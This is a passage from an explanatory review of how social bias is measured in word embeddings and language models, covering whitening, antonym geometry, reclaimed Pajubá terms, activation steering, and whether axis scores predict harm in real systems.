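In an invented example, the vocabulary has a variance of 4 along the first coordinate, which roughly represents good and bad, and 1 along the second. The kind–cruel axis is (2, 1) and the beautiful–ugly axis is (2, −1), so their cosine before whitening is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. Whitening halves the first coordinate, so the axes become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. A word lying exactly along beautiful–ugly scores 0.6 on kind–cruel before whitening and 0 afterwards.

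Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, and most unrelated pairs were nearly at right angles. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product also worked fairly well there, though the axis from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many others until they whitened the vectors. In the smaller Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product didn't reflect meaning, but their version still did. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* proposes that the ordinary dot product sometimes works because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost at right angles.

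However, right angles are weak evidence that the new dot product is correct. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applied the same whitening to categories of random words, such as one containing *toaster*, *penguin* and *cactus*, and to an untrained model's random vectors, and found the same pattern of right angles in both. Whitening pushes vectors apart, and two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions already have a typical cosine of only about 0.016. Values near zero are therefore less informative than values clearly different from zero. This objection also applies to later work such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats near-zero values as a sign that concepts are separable.

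Golechha and colleagues also found that words for joy scored around zero on a direction for sadness, where one would expect negative scores. This matters less for the axes discussed here, because the sadness direction represents a single category, whereas an axis from sadness to joy is made by subtracting one from the other, which puts them at opposite ends.

Whitening made axis scores less like human judgments, lowering the average correlation with the survey by about 20% when Kozlowski and colleagues applied it to their input tables. They conclude that whitening removes overlaps that people also perceive. This doesn't refute Park's team, who wanted to change one concept without disturbing others. But it is a serious drawback for measuring bias, because whitening, like POLAR's joint coordinates, can hide a stereotype that consists of such an overlap.

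### Is there a direction for oppositeness?

All these axes depend on pairs of opposites, so it would be useful to tell from an embedding whether two words are opposites. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, looked for a pattern that would reveal this in the difference vectors of antonym and synonym pairs. The vectors came from word2vec, GloVe, BERT's input table and two OpenAI text-embedding models. For comparison, Luisto shuffled the words within each group into random pairs.

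Luisto then used UMAP, a program designed to flatten many-dimensional data into a map while keeping neighbours together. The map showed a curved band, which Luisto calls a "swirl", with genuine antonym pairs mostly separate from shuffled ones. The swirl appeared in all the embeddings and under various settings. It generally disappeared when Luisto replaced straight-line distance with cosine distance, used other mapping programs, or joined the two vectors end to end instead of taking their difference. When the shuffled pairs were left out, it became much more diffuse in most models. Luisto has no explanation for the swirl.

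Earlier research found no single direction that separates antonyms from synonyms. This does not count against semantic axes, because hot − cold and rich − poor concern different properties and should point in different directions. The order of the words in each pair is also arbitrary, and reversing it flips the sign of the difference vector.

A simple linear classifier on the original vectors did no better than guessing, with accuracies of 0.47 to 0.52 when no word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. A small neural network applied to the UMAP coordinates reached 0.85 to 0.97, but these figures may be inflated because UMAP had also processed the test pairs. The shuffled pairs may also have revealed some of the labels, since making them requires knowing which words come from antonym pairs and which from synonym pairs. An analyst can't yet use the swirl to check a list of pole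 words.

### Words that a community has reclaimed

A model that uses context should be most useful for words whose meaning depends on who is speaking. In *Polarizations in Static Word Embeddings*, Ferro Junior, Ribeiro and Rocha (2026) studied such words in Pajubá, a dialect that LGBTQIAP+ people in Brazil, particularly trans women, developed to talk safely among themselves. *Viado*, for example, is an insult in ordinary Portuguese but can be a neutral form of address in Pajubá. The study used four static embeddings and no language model, so it illustrates the problem but does not test whether context solves it.

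About 74% of 564 dialect words had a vector. The researchers built an axis from 25 positive and 25 negative words and scored 48 terms for people and 40 for objects, all neutral within the dialect. Scores were negative in 81% of cases for the people terms and 72% for the object terms. The small gap suggests that much of the tendency toward negative scores isn't specific to identity, though some of the object words are sexual slang outside the dialect. Without scores for ordinary Portuguese words, it is unclear where neutral lies on this axis.

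The results differed when the researchers used pleasant and unpleasant pole words adapted from Caliskan's lists. In a single-group version of the WEAT on the same terms, the terms were closer to the pleasant words in three of the four embeddings. When the researchers kept only explicit identity terms such as *travesti* and *lésbica*, the terms were closer to the unpleasant words in three of the four. None of these results was statistically significant.

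Ferro Junior and colleagues interpret the reversal as a sign that reclaimed words keep their positive standard meanings while the identity terms carry the stigma. That is plausible for *guardiã* (guardian), which scored as positive in all four embeddings. The researchers also suggest that news coverage may explain the results for the identity terms, since *travesti* lay close to adjectives about criminality in three of the embeddings and newspapers often report crimes against trans people.

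Hidden states could in principle distinguish an insult from a greeting. But a language model would probably split many rare Pajubá words into pieces whose vectors were learned mostly from other words, so the missing 26% would get vectors that might not reflect their meaning.

### Moving a word and watching the answer

In a language model, researchers can change a hidden state and see how the model responds. A static embedding produces no answers, so they can only compare its scores with something outside it. To find a direction in which to change the hidden state, researchers often use contrasting prompts, for example one that begins "You are very accepting" and one that begins "You are very prejudiced". They subtract the average hidden state for one kind of prompt from the average for the other, just as they would with the vectors of pole words. Adding a multiple of this direction to the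 hidden states while the model runs is called steering.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, built a gender direction this way in eight models. They asked each model which gender a sentence described and recorded the probability of a female answer minus that of a male one. On new sentences, projections onto an ordinary difference of averages correlated with this number at 0.69 to 0.96, and projections onto a version that gives more weight to strongly gendered prompts correlated at 0.85 to 0.98. These correlations are far higher than those for human ratings, but the task is easier because the direction comes from prompts sorted by the model's own answers, and the researchers read it in later layers, where the answer is already partly formed.

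They then removed each hidden state's projection onto the direction, which is Bolukbasi's neutralise step applied inside a running model. The average size of the female–male gap, which had ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, fell to between 0.02 and 0.37. This drop is good evidence that the models use the direction. It is a doubtful measure of reduced bias, because half the sentences kept words that state the person's gender. In those sentences, a large gap is correct, and closing it makes the model worse at interpreting the text.

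In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) used the first principal component of the differences, much as Bolukbasi's team had. They made vectors for eight kinds of bias from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. One question describes police stopping a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider and asks who was driving. Mistral 7B answered David Li, but after steering it answered that it couldn't tell. Scores improved by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a test with adversarial prompts and only 1% on StereoSet, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences.

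The names of these vectors can be misleading. The contrasting prompts differed only in the answer letter, and one side gave the less stereotyped answer. The "gender" vector therefore runs from stereotyped to less stereotyped answers about gender, not from male to female, so a word's projection onto it doesn't measure how male or female the word is.

The antonym studies tested named axes more directly. Kozlowski and colleagues asked Gemma whether a word such as *winter* was more associated with *kind* or *cruel*, then moved the word's input vector towards *beautiful* by 35% of its length and asked again. If the *beautiful* and *kind* axes have a cosine of 0.3, the move also shifts *winter* towards *kind* by 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.1 of its length. This shift in the vector follows from the geometry, and the experiment tested whether the answers would shift too. The more two axes overlapped,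 the more a move along one changed answers about the other. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the average change was about 10 percentage points.

Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern when they steered hidden states. They changed only the tokens of the word being rated, so they weren't simply forcing the final token towards one answer. The pattern also suggests that the effect wasn't just disruption that any large change would cause, because then axes at right angles to the target should have affected the model's answers as much as overlapping ones.

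For bias scores, these experiments show that a word's position along an axis can influence a model's answers about it, which a correlation with ratings can't establish. They don't measure how much the word's original position contributes to the model's usual answer. A push of 35% would move a word from a cosine of 0 to about 0.33, probably much further than most words differ naturally. The model also had to choose between two adjectives, and it might never use either in ordinary text.

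The size of the effect also doesn't measure the size of a bias. Steering changed answers about a tenth as much in the 70-billion-parameter Llama as in the 3-billion one, although axis scores matched human ratings almost equally well in both. Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute this to the larger model's resistance to steering. A model with strong associations could therefore respond weakly, and because of the side effects, even a strong response may not be due to the concept the axis is named after. If moving *nurse* towards *she* makes a model call nurses kinder, we can't tell from the experiment whether gender or the general good–bad component caused the change. Repeating the move after removing the good–bad component from the axis would help to separate the two.

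## Does an axis score show that a system does harm?

An axis score alone can't show that a system does harm. It describes word vectors, and a system that uses those vectors may or may not treat people differently because of them. Association scores closely predicted unequal treatment in some experiments and hardly predicted it in others. How well they predict it depends largely on the task and on whether the score and the test of the system concern the same stereotype.

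### What a feminine "nurse" could mean

Suppose *nurse* falls towards the *she* end of a she − he axis. A reader could take this as a fact about the text, its authors, their society, or a system built on the embedding, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Claims about a text that rest on axis scores need to be checked against the text itself. For *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024), people read Wikipedia passages that mention an occupation and judged whether each passage linked it with women or men. In the paper's 2022 preprint, 87% of the gendered passages about nurses linked the occupation with women, and *nurse* also leaned female in word2vec, GloVe and BERT. But only about 40% of the gendered passages about librarians linked the occupation with women, although *librarian* leaned clearly female in word2vec and GloVe. The librarians discussed in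 Wikipedia are mostly holders of senior posts such as Librarian of Congress, who have usually been men. Using those ready-made embeddings to describe Wikipedia would give the wrong gender association for librarians.

A claim about the people who wrote the training text needs evidence of what they believe. Reporters who accurately describe a hospital where most nurses are women will produce text that associates nursing with women, whatever they think about men in nursing. A claim about society needs surveys or employment figures from the same time and place. These two sources can differ, and axis scores follow beliefs about occupations more closely than the actual makeup of the workforce.

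To support a claim about a system, researchers need to test that system. For example, they could submit the same nursing CV to a program that ranks job applicants, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and compare the ranks. The axis score for *nurse* is the same whether the program ignores the word's association with women because the CV lists qualifications, or uses that association to fill in missing information.

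### Pronouns and hate speech

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, tests whether less bias in an embedding means less bias in the systems that use it. Research on debiasing had assumed so, but the researchers knew of no earlier study that had checked.

One of their tasks was coreference resolution, in which a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", *she* refers to the farmer, but a program that associates nurses with women may pick the nurse. For the other task, detecting hate speech on Twitter, the researchers compared how well a program recognised abuse aimed at women and at men in English, and at women and at migrants in Spanish.

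To calculate correlations, they needed many embeddings with different amounts of bias. To make an embedding less biased, they deleted some stereotyped sentences from the training text, or moved the vectors of stereotyped pairs such as *she* and *housekeeper* apart after training. To make one more biased, they did the reverse. For each version, they computed WEAT effect sizes, trained the system, and measured its gap between groups in precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

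WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with coreference bias in word2vec and none in fastText. It had no overall relationship with bias in English hate speech detection. Its correlation with the recall gap was positive when the researchers adjusted finished vectors and negative when they edited the training text. In Spanish, a positive correlation appeared only for migrants, under one narrow set of conditions. Even before any adjustment, the choice of embedding method could reverse the system's bias. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for abuse aimed at men than for abuse aimed at women, and with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

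This study tested only WEAT, though it is often cited against embedding measures in general. WEAT compares the average positions of two groups of words on an axis, so the result is evidence against using such group comparisons to predict a system's behaviour. It doesn't show whether a single word's score predicts how a system handles that word.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) also objected that the WEAT lists covered subjects such as mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test was about occupations, so the two measured different stereotypes. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings per setting and took the WEAT words from each task's own data. For coreference, they compared stereotypically male and female jobs on an axis between *he*, *him* and *she*, *her*. The table shows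 the range of correlations across word2vec, fastText and several measures of system bias.

| Words used for WEAT | Coreference, gender | Hate speech, gender | Hate speech, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the task's own data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.23 to 0.24 |
| Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Using the same words in both measurements raised the correlation between WEAT scores and coreference bias from almost none to very strong, but the experiment's design favours this result. Katô and Miyao varied the bias by manipulating those same words and similar ones. The experiment therefore shows that deliberately changing the words affects both the score and the system, but not that WEAT could rank embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons, such as their training text. An embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a coreference gap of about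 10 points.

Matching the words didn't help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't make a whole tweet hateful, so the detector's decision depends on much more than the positions of a few words. In the coreference test, the program has to connect an occupation with a pronoun, which is almost what the axis measures. An axis score probably predicts a system's behaviour best when the system's decision is similar to what the axis measures.

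### Models that read whole sentences

Contextual models gave similarly mixed results. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, tested whether models with larger differences between groups on CEAT also had larger differences in the text they generated and in the output of toxicity detectors built on them. Across 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, the twelve correlations for gender, race and religion ranged from −0.42 to 0.67.

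CEAT uses pleasant and unpleasant words, but most of the output tests measured toxicity. When Cao and colleagues replaced those words with toxic and non-toxic ones, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity rose and the other stayed the same. The largest, for gender in generated text, rose from 0.21 to 0.91. That figure comes from only about a dozen models, because the others weren't suited to generating text. Many of the new correlations were also not statistically significant. The consistent direction of the changes is better evidence than any single figure that the two measurements have to concern the same thing to correlate well.

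In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), Delobelle and colleagues trained five models to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Some association scores correlated strongly with the models' gender gaps and others only weakly. With five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence about which score to trust. They also found that bias scores from the templates "There is the …" and "The … is there" had a slight negative correlation when they used one vector for the whole sentence, so scores computed this way depend too much on word order to be a dependable guide to a system's behaviour.

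### Recent evidence from large language models

People now often adapt a language model by writing a prompt instead of training it further. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bias after Prompting* that bias does carry over when a model is adapted this way. They gave four models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and recorded how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male. They measured this both from the probabilities the model gave to each possible continuation and with multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

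This is strong evidence that prompting preserves the pattern of a model's stereotypes, but it doesn't validate axis scores, because both measurements record choices about the same sentences and neither uses the positions of word vectors. The size of the bias can also change even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a prompt that gave no examples.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, found almost no connection between the status models associated with a surname and how they treated candidates with that surname. X asked eight current models to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of school for various Chilean surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite-linked surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones. X then had the models score invented candidates for university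 places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, varying only the name. In five of the models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname on these scores was practically zero by a standard set in advance.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and treatment was 0.20. With so few models, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the better evidence is Gemini, which had a very strong association that had almost no effect on its decisions. The study measured associations by asking the models direct questions rather than by computing axis scores, but there is no obvious reason a less direct measure would predict decisions better.

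These two results may be compatible, because Abdullah X's candidates came with relevant evidence about their merits. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the average bias of Llama 3 70B was under 3% in sentences where only one occupation fitted the pronoun, compared with 17% where either fitted. A model may rely on stereotypes mainly when it has little other information. If so, testing a system only on clear cases would make it look safer than it is.

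Changing a model's associations and measuring how its decisions change is a stronger test than a correlation. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues asked three models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with *women* and *men* as the possible answers. They retrained the models to make the two answers more equally likely, then used them to predict credit risk, income and employment. Gender gaps in the predictions shrank in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Jin and colleagues tested a similar idea on four tasks and also reported that reducing bias before the final training could help.

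So a model's associations can affect its decisions. But retraining changes many things at once, and Arzaghi's team measured the probabilities of answers, so their experiment doesn't show that moving the vector for *women* along an axis would have the same effect.

### Harm to whom?

Many papers on bias never state which harm they address. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems, 54 of them about embeddings. Thirty of the 146 papers were motivated by unfair distribution of jobs, credit or other resources, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by citing effects on later systems without measuring those effects. Bolukbasi's team, for example, warned that sexist embeddings "risk introducing biases of various types into real-world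 systems".

Blodgett and colleagues consider stereotypes and other demeaning portrayals harmful even when they don't affect a decision, and ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why. Suppose a writing tool uses cosine similarity to suggest related words and offers *criminal* beside the name of an ethnic group. Showing users that association does harm even if no hiring decision follows. A researcher would still have to show that the tool makes such suggestions.

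The people a system serves badly can also differ from the people described in a text. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, illustrate this with an imaginary population that includes northerners and southerners. Southerners use *northern* as an insult, and a program that recognises negative remarks has learned this. If an engineer makes *northern* neutral, the program misses half of the southerners' negative remarks. It gets no better at classifying northerners' remarks, because northerners never use the word.

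The example proves only that a system can have one kind of fairness without the other. Cabello and colleagues also found no correlation between association scores and equal performance for different groups of users in widely used language models. An axis score may therefore be relevant to how a system portrays women but not to whether it works as well for women as for men.

### Testing the measure itself

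Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, trace many harms to a mismatch between a concept and the number used to measure it. One of their examples is Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly income. If someone received one monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and the next on 29 April, the system could count £2,000 as a single month's income and cut the benefit, even though it had recorded each payment correctly. Similarly, a cosine can be calculated correctly and still not measure unfair treatment.

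A measure can fail because it gives unstable results (it is unreliable) or because it measures the wrong thing (it is invalid). *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) recommends judging reliability and validity separately because problems with each call for different remedies. If the score of *nurse* changes with every set of pole words, a better set may help, but adding pole words won't help if the score is stable and doesn't predict what a hiring program does.

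Bommasani and Liang turned these ideas into eight tests, six for validity and two for reliability. They applied the tests to their own measures and some earlier ones, but the tests can be applied to axis scores too.

A measure has *face validity* if its results look plausible. Gender axes meet this standard, since *nurse* leans female and *carpenter* leans male. This is a weak test, because researchers tend to accept the results they expected.

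A measure has *content validity* if its calculation fits the concept it is meant to measure. An axis score subtracts one association from another, so it fits if bias means unequal association. One measure, by Manzini and colleagues, doesn't fit even that definition because it adds the similarities to *man* and *woman* instead of subtracting one from the other. Axis scores don't fit if bias means unfair treatment, because the formula doesn't include any decision about a person.

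Bommasani and Liang also argue that bias is always relative to a reference. The Wikipedia passages about nurses, at 87% female, lean strongly female compared with an even split, but would lean slightly male compared with a workforce that is 90% female. An axis score can't be compared with a workforce's gender split in this way, because a cosine isn't a percentage. Bommasani and Liang's measure for embeddings divides the difference between two similarities by their sum, so similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.2. But cosines can be negative, and 0.05 and −0.04 would give 9, when the maximum should be 1.

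*Convergent validity* means that a measure agrees with other credible measures of the same thing. Axis scores agree well with surveys on gender and less well on class and race.

*Predictive validity* means that a measure agrees with something related to what it measures, which for Bommasani and Liang was employment. They used the same word lists for every measure, so any differences between the measures' results come from the formulas. For gender, the table shows each measure's rank correlation with US employment figures, first across ten decades, using the average over occupations in each decade, and then across 104 occupations in 2010.

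| Measure | Ten decades | 104 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Caliskan and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Garg and colleagues, cosine | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Garg and colleagues, distance | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Bommasani and Liang | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The results are a good reason to build an axis by averaging, because the measures in the top two rows use a principal component and the others use averages. Bommasani and Liang's measure ranked first for decades but did worse than three simpler measures for individual occupations. The decade results are based on only ten points. Garg's cosine and distance scores also differ widely for decades, although they give similar results for individual occupations.

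The test compares axis scores with the makeup of the workforce. A score can match the workforce closely without affecting any system's decisions, so the test provides no evidence about harm.

*Hypothesis validity* is the extent to which a measure helps to answer scientific questions. Bommasani and Liang examined eight debiased embeddings, all of which had improved on the bias measure their makers targeted. On Bommasani and Liang's measure, six had become more biased, one was unchanged and one had improved. They also found more gender bias in GPT-2's internal vectors than in its training text, but most of the increase didn't appear in 250,000 texts that the model generated. They used a classifier for the vectors and word counts for the texts, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's output from its vectors.

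A measure has *consequential validity* if using it does some good. HELM, a widely used benchmark, has adopted Bommasani and Liang's measures, but adoption alone doesn't show a benefit. A clear danger with axis scores is that a developer will remove the gender direction, report a score near zero and never test the product.

The two reliability tests are *inter-annotator agreement* and *sensitivity*. Axis scores need no annotators, but someone has to choose the pole words, so a comparable test would have several analysts choose them independently. For sensitivity, Bommasani and Liang cut their word lists to three or five words and found that results from static embeddings still correlated with the originals at about 0.9. Words drawn from the same list are more alike than words from different authors' lists, which have given conflicting results.

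The eight tests leave out discriminant validity, one of the seven components of validity that *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) takes from Jacobs and Wallach. Discriminant validity concerns what else a measure captures besides its target. Axis scores are weakest on this component, since word frequency and social class can both affect a gender score, and a measure with this problem could still pass all eight tests.

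Bommasani and Liang write that bias, as language researchers understand it, is only loosely connected to precise accounts of harm. They leave the question of harm open and call for studies of particular systems and the people who use them.

### When the association is the finding

These objections don't apply to studies of the associations themselves, such as the one by Kozlowski's team. Blodgett and colleagues left such research out of their survey, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still recommend WEAT for describing human texts.

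The method has advantages for this purpose. Once the vectors exist, scoring 50,000 words takes a subtraction and a cosine for each word, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant's team had to label ten thousand tweets by hand to test one task in one language. Anyone with the same vectors and word lists can repeat the calculation and see how each pole word affects the score. The method also works on historical text.

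An axis score can also help an auditor decide what to test. If *nurse* leans strongly female in the embedding a hiring program uses, a sensible first test is how the program treats applications from male nurses. The test is still worth running if the score is near zero, because the program may have learned the stereotype from its own training data.
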